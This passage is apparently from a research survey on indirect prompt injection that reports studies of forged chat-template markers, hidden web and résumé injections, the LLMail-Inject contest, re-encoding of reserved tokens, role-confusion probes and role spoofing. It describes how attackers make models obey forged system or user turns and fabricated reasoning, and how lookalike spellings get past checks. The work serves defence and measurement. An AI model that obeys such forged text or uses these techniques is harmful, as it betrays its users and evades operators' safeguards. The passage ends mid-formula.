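| Labels such as "Human:" | Letters and a colon | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | Square and angle brackets | 0.33 | 33% | 0% |
| ChatML, the format Qwen3 uses | Angle brackets | 0.00 | 15% | 10% |
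| Llama 3 | Angle brackets | 0.00 | 56% | 12% |
| XML tags | Angle brackets | 0.00 | 94% | 75% |

Handlebars disables a marker only if the marker contains a character with special meaning in HTML. Role prefixes and Markdown headings contain none, so both kinds of slot output them unchanged. The escaping follows the grammar of a browser, but a language model reads the result, which is the mismatch that Sassaman and colleagues warned about.

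The full experiment had 16 scenarios from eight kinds of application, including customer support and email triage. Each prompt contained a secret and an instruction never to reveal it. The attack text asked for either the code word or the secret. The scenarios and attack goals, combined with both kinds of slot, all seven families and a set of harmless controls, made 480 combinations per model. Rashidi ran each combination three times on each of four models, for 5,760 trials. No harmless control produced a code word or a secret.

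Escaping had a small effect overall. On the code-word attack, it lowered success from 97 to 91 percent on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 68 to 54 percent on GPT-4o mini. The drop from 96 to 94 percent on GPT-4.1 mini could be chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 never printed the code word or revealed the secret. The other three models revealed the secret in 13 to 35 percent of trials with triple braces, and escaping made no statistically significant difference for any of them.

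The averages are small partly because escaping cannot affect families without angle brackets, and partly because the models tend to obey a bare instruction. The attack without markers succeeded in 96 percent of trials on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 100 percent on GPT-4.1 mini, so a forged marker could add little. On GPT-4o mini, it succeeded more often than attacks in any of the three real chat formats. That comparison is imperfect because Rashidi also wrapped the developer's instructions in each family's markers, so the rows of the table differ in more than the attack. Still, an attacker would have had little need for markers against these three models.

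The results for single families rest on only 16 scenarios each, and Rashidi does not claim statistical significance for them. The statistical tests for whole models are somewhat lenient because they treat repeated runs of the same prompt as independent. All four models date from 2025 or earlier. More importantly, Rashidi used hosted models, which received the markers as ordinary text. Rashidi expects the choice of slot to matter more on a server that converts marker strings into reserved tokens, as vLLM does.

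Rashidi advises developers to keep the escaping on, since it has no downside, and to neutralise the markers of the chat format they use. Other template engines escape different characters, so each would need its own table of which markers survive.

### Injections on the public web

The largest count of injections outside the laboratory comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public web archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Most of the phrases tell a model to drop its instructions, change its role or reveal its context. They found more cases through Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected servers. Two reviewers then sorted the matches, partly by grouping similar ones, and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

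In Common Crawl alone, 12,075 of 27,860 matches were confirmed as injections. The rest were harmless text such as tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. The confirmed injections were on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million addresses searched. At that rate, a check with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent would raise about 1,000 false alarms per million pages and at most about 8 true ones. But an assistant does not read pages at random, and an attacker targeting it will choose pages it is likely to open.

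Many of these injections come from site owners who want to keep automated readers away. More than half are meant to disrupt the reader, for example by making it return random numbers, and about a quarter are objections to the reuse of personal or copyrighted material. Only 13 are meant to extract secrets. The wording is repetitive, with 54 templates covering 95 percent of the injections. Of all the injections, 99 percent simply replace the model's task with another one.

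Khodayari and colleagues do not report what share of the injections contained forged markers, role prefixes, padding or invisible characters, and none of their eight labels for prompting techniques covers these forms. The ten most widespread templates, which account for almost three quarters of the injections, are plain prose as the study prints them. One of the ten, with 458 copies on a single site, begins with "AI:". The prefix is used there to address the reader, not to start a new speaker's turn, but a broad list of role prefixes would still catch it.

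These results don't establish that forged markers are rare, for two reasons. First, Khodayari and colleagues removed punctuation and extra whitespace before grouping the prompts, so unusual copies may be hidden behind an ordinary template. Second, they searched for known phrases, which favours prose and would miss a page that forged a system message and then gave an order in new words. Many of the search terms ask for task replacement, which partly explains why it accounts for 99 percent. They describe their count as a lower bound and note that it misses obfuscated and non-English injections.

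About 87 percent of the injections in the study were hidden from human visitors by the structure of the page. About 70 percent of all the injections were in places that a browser never displays, such as code comments and the headers that a server sends before the page. Others were in tiny or low-contrast text, or behind another element. The sentences contained nothing odd, so once software has extracted the text from the page, a hidden sentence looks like any other and would meet none of the three conditions in the check described earlier.

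A check on origin could work better if it judged each piece of text separately instead of the whole page. Software that renders the page can record whether each piece of text was visible, and Khodayari and colleagues suggest treating invisibility as a warning sign. Stopping the model at every hidden sentence would be impractical because ordinary pages contain plenty of harmless hidden text, such as closed menus and descriptions for search engines. The software could instead give the assistant only what a visitor would see. This would have removed about 87 percent of the injections in the sample, though the people who write injections could respond by making them visible.

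Khodayari and colleagues also tested how often the injections work by giving 100 of them, inside the original pages, to 13 models and asking for a summary of each page. The models followed the injection in 3.9 percent of runs when software had reduced the page to plain text, 1.1 percent when they received the HTML, and 0.2 percent when they received the server's full response. Models may use the markup to recognise that a sentence was hidden. But the longer versions also caused errors in 20 to 26 percent of runs, mostly because the page did not fit into the model's input, so part of the drop may come from models failing to answer at all.

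Google published a similar study of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its threat analysts searched several monthly snapshots for popular injection phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each match fitted the surrounding document, and reviewed the results by hand. Most matches were again harmless, often research papers or educational posts. The real injections included pranks, attempts to promote a business and pages that tried to deter AI agents. Malicious cases were mostly crude, but their number rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give a total or the share of injections that had forged markers or other structural anomalies.

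Neither study covers email, and both largely miss social networks and pages behind a login. An attacker with a specific target is more likely to use one of these routes than a public page. In 2025, for instance, Microsoft issued a vulnerability notice for an email injection attack on its 365 Copilot assistant.

### Injections in résumés and code

Job applications are a rare source of injections written for personal advantage. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, Akdemir and Levy print 13 passages from real résumés on the job site Indeed. In every case they identified, the applicant had hidden the passage from recruiters in very small white text. All 13 are plain prose, and most tell the model to forget its instructions and praise the candidate.

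None of the passages contains a chat marker. Four open with a label and a colon, but the labels refer to ChatGPT, AI in general or a prompt, not to a chat role such as system or user. A check with a list of role names would therefore let all 13 through. Adding "ChatGPT:" to the list would catch only one, because another applicant wrote the name with a space. It would also flag an honest applicant who lists "ChatGPT: advanced" among their skills. A limit on font size would have caught all 13, but only in software that reads the résumé's formatting as well as its text.

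The 13 passages are examples, so they cannot show how common each form is among all applicants. They differ from the injections researchers write for their own tests. Akdemir and Levy had a language model generate ten injections and then edited them, and two of these begin with a heading that imitates an official system notice. Structural checks may find more in a benchmark made from such texts than they would in real résumés.

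Attackers have also begun to aim injections at AI systems that screen code. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company found scripts on its Workers platform with hidden instructions meant to manipulate its detection systems.

### A contest in which attackers could adapt

For *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest from December 2024 to April 2025 in which 839 participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant. To win, an email had to get past a defence and make the assistant send a message to a given address. Participants learned after each attempt which stages had succeeded, whereas people who plant text on a web page rarely learn whether it worked. The participants made 461,640 submissions, with 208,095 distinct texts.

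Abdelnabi and colleagues say that top-ranked teams frequently forged markers for the user's turn, the assistant's turn and the end of a message, so that the model would treat part of the email as a new prompt. They also publish accounts by five of the most successful teams, all of which describe forged markers or role tags of some kind. One team tested its attacks with and without the markers and reports that they raised its success rate considerably. Another found that a structure that worked on one level of the contest usually worked on others.

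The organisers responded in the second phase by removing special tokens from the input. They publish accounts from two teams in that phase, and both used lookalikes. One wrote strings that resembled markers for tool output, and the other used XML-style tags that named the user. The second phase was much harder for attackers, and none of them beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o mini. But the organisers had also improved their detectors, added warnings to the system prompt and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks, so the results don't show how much removing special tokens contributed.

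Abdelnabi and colleagues do not report what share of all submissions contained forged markers, padding or role prefixes. Their labels distinguish only direct instructions, obfuscation and social engineering. They published every submission, so a simple search could count the exact marker strings, though lookalikes would take more work. The winners' accounts cannot replace this count, because they describe only a few very successful teams, and a team may mention a marker it used in only some of its emails.

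Injections written in plain prose could also succeed. One successful email, which a structural check would let through, reads like a note from a stressed colleague who asks for a confirmation to go out quickly and offers pizza and beer in return.

Judging by the logs, attacks also seem to become less effective when attackers make them inconspicuous. In the main phase, the assistant called its email tool for about 19 percent of the submissions that a defence had flagged, but for only 4 percent of those that no defence had flagged. The organisers recorded what the model would have done even when a defence caught the email. Fewer than 1 percent of all submissions passed every stage. Some of the unflagged emails were probably harmless probes of the defences, which exaggerates the difference. The detectors also responded to much more than form, so the figures do not show how much effectiveness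 an attacker would lose by evading a structural check alone.

Some attacks from the contest still work on models newer than its targets, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o mini. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the contest on GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning, 22.8 percent succeeded. They later had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on techniques from the contest. Of these, 18 percent succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 2 percent against GPT-5.2, without any adjustment to either model.

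Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, merged 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions and sorted several thousand of them by how the text works on a model. One of their six classes, structural spoofing, covers text formatted to look as if it came from a more trusted source, such as the system prompt. They found that attacks usually combine several techniques, so attacks don't divide neatly into those with markers and those in prose. The same email can contain both a forged user turn and an urgent plea. They also found that contestants in LLMail-Inject favoured kinds of attack that standard benchmarks test too little.

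Forged markers may have been more common in the contest than on the open web because the contestants knew which two models they were attacking. A forged marker works best if it matches the target's own chat template, and contestants could try again whenever one failed. Someone who puts an injection in a résumé or a web page usually does not know which model will read it, so plain English is the safer choice. If this explanation is right, even an accurate count of markers on the web would understate the risk to an assistant whose model is publicly known.

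## Experiments that change only how a forged marker is encoded

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) reports that wrapping injected instructions in forged chat-template markers raised the average attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, from 5.18 to 32.05 percent. The models may be responding to the markers' characters or to the reserved tokens that the tokenizer converts them into. Encoding the markers as ordinary text removes only the reserved tokens, so it protects a model only to the extent that the model is responding to those tokens.

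Chang and colleagues also tried writing the markers in lookalike Unicode characters. On a large Qwen3 model, the attack's success rate fell from 54.8 to 17.5 percent, the same as with no markers. But the lookalikes differ from real markers in both characters and tokens, so this test can't show which of the two the model had responded to.

### Identical text in two encodings

Zhan and colleagues kept the characters of each forged marker the same and changed only the tokens that encoded them. They ran open-weight models on their own servers, so they could supply token numbers directly and choose how to encode each marker. Their test cases came from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent working on a user's task reads a simulated tool response that contains an attacker's instruction. In "direct harm" cases, the instruction tells the agent to use a harmful tool, and in "data stealing" cases,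 it tells the agent to send the user's data to the attacker. They sampled 400 cases of each type and used four forged markers in each case to make the instruction look like a system message.

They compared four versions of each case:

| Condition | Forged markers | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | Reserved tokens | None |
| Split | The same characters as ordinary tokens | 7 to 33, inside the markers |
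| Matched | Reserved tokens | As many as in the split condition, but in ordinary words of the same tool response |
| Plain labels | None, only role names written as words | Not matched |

The first three versions decode to exactly the same text. A drop from the reserved to the split condition could have two causes. The markers are no longer reserved, but splitting them also makes the prompt longer, and a model may react to an unusual segmentation whatever the text contains. The matched condition helps separate these causes because it has as many tokens as the split condition but keeps the markers reserved. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) isolates sensitivity to segmentation in a similar way, by comparing a model's outputs for one string under several tokenizations.

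Zhan and colleagues call the difference between them the identity gap:

identity gap = attack success rate (matched) − attack success rate (split)

For direct harm on Llama-3.1-8B, the rates are 97.8 and 39.7 percent, a gap of 58.1 percentage points. The published gap is 58.2 because the rates in the table are rounded. The measure probably understates the effect slightly, because the matched condition cuts ordinary words into pieces that the tokenizer would never produce. If this confuses the model, it lowers the matched rate and narrows the gap.

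They ran each configuration three to five times with the models set to pick the most likely token at every step. Results still varied slightly because the server groups requests differently each time, which changes how its arithmetic is rounded. They counted a gap as established only if it was statistically significant on a paired test in every run.

### Results on four model families

| Model | Attack type | Plain labels | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap (points) |
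|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 8.0% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 57.8% | 39.3% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 39.3 |
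| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 41.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.5 |

The extra tokens alone made almost no difference, since the reserved and matched rates were always within 1.7 points of each other. On three of the four families, re-encoding the markers lowered the attack success rate by 39 to 66 points. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B, attacks with re-encoded markers succeeded even less often than attacks with plain labels.

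Qwen3-8B is the exception. Re-encoding the markers lowered attack success by 8 points on direct harm and had no measurable effect on data stealing, and the re-encoded markers still succeeded far more often than plain labels. This model responds mainly to the characters in the marker. When Zhan and colleagues capitalized one letter of each re-encoded marker, success fell by 39 points on Qwen3-8B but changed by less than 10 points on the other models. On Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, re-encoding lowered success on direct harm by 18 points.

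Qwen3-8B normally writes out some reasoning before it acts. With reasoning switched off, the attack success rate with re-encoded markers fell from 75.3 to 35.8 percent, while the rate with reserved tokens rose slightly, so the gap widened from 8 to about 50 points. On Qwen3-32B, the gap roughly doubled, to 35 points. This is probably because a reserved token makes the model treat what follows as a new message immediately, whereas with re-encoded markers the model has to infer from the text that a new message seems to have begun, and reasoning helps it do that.

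The large gaps barely changed when Zhan and colleagues drew new samples of cases or used different software to run the models. Moving the matched condition's extra tokens right next to the markers reduced the gap by more than 3 points only on Llama-3.1, where the gap stayed above 40 points.

The wording of the forged text matters more. With two other forged conversations, the gap on Llama-3.1 was 55 and 62 points. On Qwen3-8B, it was 19 points with one conversation, and there was no gap with the other, where about 94 percent of attacks succeeded in every condition. On GLM-4.5, forging a user message instead of a system message cut the gap from 59 to 34 points, because re-encoded user markers worked much better than re-encoded system markers. A single figure for how much re-encoding protects a model is therefore only a rough guide.

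### An earlier test that found no effect

Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, had already run a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B and reached the opposite conclusion. They selected injections that succeeded with forged markers and failed without them, then broke each role marker into single characters. The probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00 to 99.99 percent. When they removed the markers' brackets instead, it fell to 0.05 percent. They concluded that the attack depends on text shaped like a tag and does not need the reserved tokens.

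Zhan and colleagues found a gap of 54 points when they split the markers into single characters on their own Qwen3-8B cases. They think their result differs from that of Deng and colleagues because Deng's team reported a probability rather than the share of attacks that succeeded. A probability that starts at nearly 100 percent can stay there even when many attacks begin to fail.

To test this explanation, Zhan and colleagues took a similar measurement on their own data, starting each output with the opening of a tool call and recording how likely the model then was to name the attacker's tool. On Qwen3-8B, the probability was above 99 percent in every selected case, and splitting the markers lowered the average only from 99.998 to 99.860 percent. On Llama-3.1, where the average started lower, it dropped from 95.5 to 55.7 percent. Deng and colleagues' selection of cases does not explain their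 result either, since the same selection raised the ordinary gap on Qwen3-8B from 8 to 13 points.

The ceiling explanation is convincing for this measure, but it does not show what would have happened with the injections that Deng and colleagues used, which an automated search had optimised. Those may really work without reserved tokens, as one of the alternative forged conversations did on Qwen3-8B. The reconstructed reading may also miss attacks that fail for another reason. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B resisted re-encoded markers almost entirely by making no tool call, which cannot happen when the output has to begin with one.

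The dispute also shows that the method of re-encoding matters. Encoding the marker as single characters rather than the tokenizer's usual pieces made the attack 47 points weaker on Qwen3-8B but 11 points stronger on Llama-3.1. An operator choosing between the two methods would have to test them on the model they use.

### When the model would have obeyed anyway

Yang and colleagues ran an independent test and found a smaller effect. They gave five open-weight models a simple task, such as classifying the sentiment of a text, and added an instruction to print a certain string. Without markers, the models followed the instruction in 62.4 percent of cases. When it came after a forged user turn, they followed it in 92.8 percent of cases with re-encoded markers and 99.9 percent with reserved tokens. Markers that only looked right therefore raised the success rate by about 30 points, and reserved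 tokens raised it by another 7. With an instruction in a different style, which the models followed even more readily, the reserved tokens added nothing on average.

These attacks also had little room to become more effective. The results changed when Yang and colleagues added a sentence to the system message telling the model to treat the user's message as data. The table shows the results for the forged user turn.

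| Model, with the warning in its system message | No markers | Re-encoded markers | Reserved tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 65.2% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% |

On the two smallest models, the warning stopped nearly all injections without markers but almost none with reserved tokens. On GPT-OSS-20B, neither the warning nor the encoding had any effect. Without the warning, Llama-3.1 followed at least 99.7 percent of the forged turns in either encoding. Reserved tokens therefore seem to matter most when a model would otherwise resist. This fits the large gaps in the tests by Zhan and colleagues, where a tool result contains an instruction to do something the user never wanted.

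Re-encoding can also make attacks succeed more often. When Yang and colleagues forged a system message instead of a user turn, without the warning, re-encoding raised the average success rate from 46.9 to 68.0 percent, and the rate on Llama-3.1 from 25.7 to 90.9 percent. They point out that once the markers are ordinary text, the forged message stays inside the current turn. In their tests that turn belonged to the user, whose instructions a model normally follows. Zhan and colleagues also forged system messages on Llama-3.1, but inside a tool result, and there re-encoding greatly reduced success. The difference may come from whether the forged text ends up in a user's turn or a tool result. If so, re-encoding is safer for tool results than for documents that the software pastes into a user's message, and stopping is the better response for those documents.

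### Where a reserved token gets its authority

Zhan and colleagues also tested the learned vectors of reserved tokens by replacing only the vectors at the forged markers and keeping every token of the reserved condition in place. On Llama-3.1, the attack succeeded in 98.2 percent of direct-harm cases with the original vectors and 58.4 percent with the average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary pieces. It succeeded in 96.1 percent with the vector of a different reserved token and 98.4 percent with the vector of one ordinary token.

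On Llama-3.1, the marker's authority therefore comes from having a suitable vector at the marker's position, not from one particular token number. The results for Qwen3-8B are harder to interpret because re-encoding weakened the attack by only about 6 points in this experiment. The other reserved token also kept the attack at full strength on Qwen3-8B, but the ordinary token did not.

On Qwen3-8B, the substitute was a token that marks the end of a text and pads the input. A structural check could miss such a token if its list was compiled by running sample conversations through the chat template. It is safer to list every reserved token in the vocabulary, including those that never appear in a normal conversation, although the experiment did not test whether an attacker could get the same effect by typing the token's characters.

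To find out whether the preference for reserved tokens comes from training, Zhan and colleagues compared three chat models with their base versions, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Base models don't end their turn, so counting their tool calls would not work. The researchers instead used logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. For each of 200 cases, they subtracted the score of the user's tool from that of the attacker's tool, then measured how much this difference changed between the split and matched conditions. A positive change means that reserved tokens favoured the attacker.

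| Model | Gap in the base version (logits) | Gap in the chat version (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.15 | 7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | 0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | 0.33 |

None of the base versions substantially preferred the reserved tokens, and two slightly disfavoured them. The gap rose from base to chat in all three pairs, though by very different amounts. Zhan and colleagues suggest that chat training teaches the preference because reserved markers appear in it only at genuine boundaries, so nothing in that training teaches the model to discount them. The comparison shows when the preference appears but does not test this explanation, since chat training changes many other things about a model.

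### Complete agent tasks and tool markers

Unlike InjecAgent, AgentDojo actually runs the tools, often over several steps, and counts an attack as successful only if it reaches its goal. Across 409 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, Zhan and colleagues measured gaps of 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 points on Qwen3-32B. On Qwen3-8B, the gap was 27 points for travel tasks and 2 points for banking tasks.

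The gaps are smaller than on InjecAgent partly because fewer attacks succeed even in the matched condition. In a separate set of banking tasks, for example, success on Llama-3.1 fell from 19.1 percent in the matched condition to 6.7 percent in the split condition. The gap is only 12 points, but re-encoding cut successful attacks by about two thirds.

Re-encoding did not noticeably interfere with ordinary work. In a test on 57 user tasks without injections, the agent completed 69.0 percent with re-encoding and 64.9 percent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more, so it was too small to rule out a moderate loss.

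Reserved tokens also make forged tool results more effective. Zhan and colleagues built a forged tool result from tool markers alone and found gaps of 9 to 20 points between the two encodings on the four models they tested. With reserved tokens, the forged tool results were 18 to 51 points less effective than forged system messages. Yang and colleagues found a larger effect on Qwen-3.8-27B, where re-encoding cut the success rate of a forged tool result from 66.2 to 14.5 percent. A common Hugging Face setting for re-encoding leaves tool markers intact in many models, so an operator who relies on it would miss this benefit on those models.

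### What a check for reserved tokens can prevent

When forged markers were re-encoded, 75 percent of direct-harm attacks on Qwen3-8B still succeeded. A check that stops the model at any text that would produce a reserved token blocks these attacks as well. If the attacker then switches to plain labels, the success rate on Qwen3-8B drops to 20 percent.

On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B, plain labels worked better than re-encoded markers, so stopping the model instead of re-encoding the markers would not further hinder an attacker who tried both. Plain labels contain no reserved tokens, so only the check's separate list of role prefixes could catch them.

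An attacker who searches for other spellings of the marker regains most of the success lost to re-encoding. The success rate reaches 81 percent on Qwen3-8B, 92 percent on Llama-3.1, 70 percent on GLM-4.5 and 73 percent on Seed-OSS-36B, 2 to 12 points below the rates without re-encoding. The altered spellings contain no reserved tokens, so an exact check would let them through too. The search takes some effort, but anyone can download an open-weight model and test attacks on it without the operator seeing the failed attempts.

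A check that looks only for reserved tokens is therefore most useful against people who copy a published chat template and do not test alternatives. It takes little compute and blocks an attack that succeeds in most InjecAgent cases, but an operator cannot treat the rates in the split condition as the remaining risk.

Newer models still seem vulnerable. Edelman and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 carried out injected office tasks in 47.8 percent of cases, compared with 49.8 percent when the user requested them, even though the forged markers were ordinary text. The attack also imitated a user's style.

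Researchers have measured the identity gap only on open-weight models that they run themselves. Outsiders can't choose the encoding on a hosted service that accepts only text, so they can't tell how much its model relies on reserved tokens. Some of these services already reject or re-encode marker strings, so a check for reserved tokens would mainly give their customers the option to stop the model.

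## Experiments on how models decide who is speaking

Forged markers can work even when no reserved token reaches the model, so models must also use other cues to tell who is speaking. Ye and colleagues call it role confusion when a model treats text as coming from a different role than the one the chat template assigned. An attacker who causes it gains the authority of the imitated role. The danger is greatest when the model mistakes text from a web page or an email for the user's.

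### Measuring roles inside a model

A role probe is a small classifier that estimates a token's role from the token's vector inside the model, where the vector also reflects the preceding text. Ordinary chats are poor training material for it, because text between user markers usually also sounds like a user. The classifier might then learn to recognise the style instead of the effect of the markers. Ye and colleagues avoided this by keeping the text the same and changing only the role:

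1. They took 250 passages of neutral text, mostly from web pages, of up to 1,024 tokens each.
2. They made five copies of each passage and put them between the model's own markers for the system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool roles. (The reasoning role holds the notes that some models write before they answer.)
3. They ran the model on all 1,250 copies and recorded the vector of every token except the markers.
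4. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that predicts the role from the vector.

A text's position could still have indicated its role, since some chat templates put the assistant's answer after a block of reasoning. Ye and colleagues therefore inserted random filler of varying length so that text in every role appeared at similar positions.

For a token *t* with the vector *h*, the probe gives a probability for each role. The probability for the user role is called Userness:

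Userness(*t*) = *P*(user | *h*)

The first test on real text used a chat with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning scored an average of 85 percent for the reasoning role, while the user's messages and the assistant's answers scored 3 and 5 percent. When the researchers deleted every marker, the reasoning still scored 83 percent. They then put the whole chat between user markers, and the reasoning scored 85 percent for the reasoning role and 2 percent for the user role, so the way the text was written affected the scores more than the markers did.

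To reproduce the conflict between style and markers in an indirect injection, Ye and colleagues ran 200 conversations with messages from real users through four open-weight models. Between the correct markers, the users' text had an average Userness of 84 to nearly 100 percent, depending on the model. Placing the text between tool markers lowered this slightly, to 76 to 88 percent, and the probability for the tool role never exceeded 20 percent.

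The system role depends more on position. On gpt-oss-20b, text without markers scored close to 100 percent for the system role at the start of the input, and the score fell steadily from there. A genuine system message that began at the hundredth token scored about 5 percent.

These figures come from models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the method works only if a linear classifier can separate a model's vectors for different roles. Ye and colleagues found that the user and assistant roles were separable in every model they tried, but the reasoning role was separable less often. A high Userness means only that a token's vector resembles those that user markers produce in neutral text, and doesn't show whether the model will obey the text.

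### From role confusion to obedience

In one experiment, Ye and colleagues added fabricated reasoning to 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. The reasoning imitated the target model's own style and concluded that the request was allowed. Six OpenAI models that had complied with at most 4 percent of the requests alone complied with about 60 percent on average when the reasoning was added. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones.

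The researchers then had another language model reword each passage in more ordinary language while keeping the argument. Average success fell from 61 to 10 percent. On gpt-oss-20b, the probe's score for the reasoning role fell from 79 to 29 percent. Changing only the clipped sentence structure cut success to 26 percent, and replacing a single two-word phrase cut it to 42 percent. Rewording could have made the argument less persuasive, but absurd justifications also succeeded, so this probably doesn't explain such a large drop.

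Fabricated reasoning also worked on agents summarising a web page. Without it, a hidden command to upload a file of secrets succeeded in at most 2 percent of cases on most of the models and 26 percent on gpt-oss-20b. With it, the command succeeded in 56 to 70 percent. By June 2026, according to Ye and colleagues, the leading closed models could mostly resist fabricated reasoning. They seem to do so by treating text that looks like their own reasoning as suspect, not by tracking roles correctly.

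Users have no single style that an experimenter could remove, so Ye and colleagues used a different method to test ordinary injections. They kept one command fixed and wrote 212 frames to put around it. Some frames stated that the user had written the command, some named another role, and others imitated chat formats. The researchers measured the Userness of only the command's tokens, excluding the frame and the rest of the page. Frames that named the user made up 24 percent of the total but all of the top 5 percent by Userness. Even the plain prefix "User:" raised the score.

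Across 1,000 trials, the agent's rate of carrying out the command rose almost steadily with Userness, from 2 percent in the lowest-scoring group to 70 percent in the highest. The relationship also held among frames that all named the user, so the role named in the frame does not fully explain it. The probe could also serve as a detector, because it reads the input before the model writes anything.

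A score can predict a model's behaviour without measuring its cause. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from conflicts between system and user instructions about matters such as output format. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97 percent accuracy, while a classifier given only the type of conflict and the wording of the instructions reached 80 percent. The researchers then changed the model's vectors in the direction that best separated the two outcomes on four of the conflicts, which should have made it follow the system message more often. Compliance rose only from 13 to 16 percent. A different direction, averaged from four separate probes, raised it to 53 percent.

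The rewording experiment is better evidence of cause than the 1,000 trials because it changed the style directly, and the attack success rate fell sharply. The trials show that Userness is a useful warning sign, but a frame that raises Userness may also make the command more convincing in some other way.

### A real user's request as the baseline

Edelman and colleagues compared real user requests with ones forged by an attacker impersonating the user, an attack they call role spoofing. For each model, they drew more than a hundred random pairs of tasks from AgentDojo's office environment. In the control condition, the user asked for the first task and, once the agent had finished, for the second. In the injection condition, the user asked only for the first, and a tool result contained a forged continuation of the conversation that requested the second. The servers encoded all forged markers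 as ordinary text.

| Model | Task done when injected | Task done when the user asked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |

The last column divides the injected rate by the requested rate. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 29.7 percent of the time, but the model did the same tasks no more often for a real user, so the low success rate is not evidence of resistance. Its ratio is just over 100 percent, and the difference from 100 percent is within the margin of error.

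The experiment gave the attacker an advantage because it inserted the forged text into tool results unchanged. AgentDojo normally writes tool results in YAML, a data format that escapes some characters. With YAML restored, the attack on GPT-5.4 still reached a ratio of 87 percent, but the attack on Claude Opus 5 failed. With JSON, another common format, and with quotation marks and line breaks escaped, the ratios were 83 and 84 percent.

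Edelman and colleagues also built a simpler test from 24 tasks in areas such as email, bank accounts and heating. Any task could be the user's request or the attacker's, so a model could not resist the attack by recognising the tasks attackers tend to choose. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and both versions of Claude Opus, each followed the forged request over the user's in at least 98.5 percent of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 72.5 percent, but its ratio on AgentDojo was 96.3 percent, which suggests that its partial resistance does not extend to other settings.

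### The "who said what" test

These attacks imitated both the user's way of writing and the format of a new message, so they cannot show which of the two fooled the models. To separate them, Edelman and colleagues gave models a finished conversation, quoted a few words that occurred in it only once, and asked whether the message containing them was a tool result. They compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" with the truth. The test has two versions:

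- In the misleading-content version, the researchers took several consecutive messages from a real agent conversation and put their contents into one message, without any markers between them. A sentence that a user wrote could then be part of a tool result.
- In the fake-structure version, they filled every message with random web text, so that the content gave no hint of the speaker. They then put imitation markers and role names inside a message.

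Models differed in which version misled them. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely fooled by misleading content but failed on fake structure. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, failed completely on both. Few of the models seemed to rely on the genuine markers alone.

It is clearer that both cues matter than how much each one does. For each model, Edelman and colleagues tried several kinds of imitation marker and reported the most effective, which makes the effect of fake structure look stronger. They also warn that the results depend on how they worded the question. A model may also correctly identify the speaker when asked, yet still follow the speaker's instruction.

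### Why models don't learn the correct rule

If outside text cannot contain reserved tokens, a model can tell who is speaking by finding the most recent reserved token that opened a message and reading the role name after it. Edelman and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, needs only two layers to do this.

In the first layer, each token records whether a genuine or an imitation start marker comes directly before it. In the second, the model scores all earlier tokens and reads the role almost entirely from the one with the highest score. When the network uses only structure, the token at position *j* has the score

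score(*j*) = *κj* + *β*(*n* + *r* + *ηf*)

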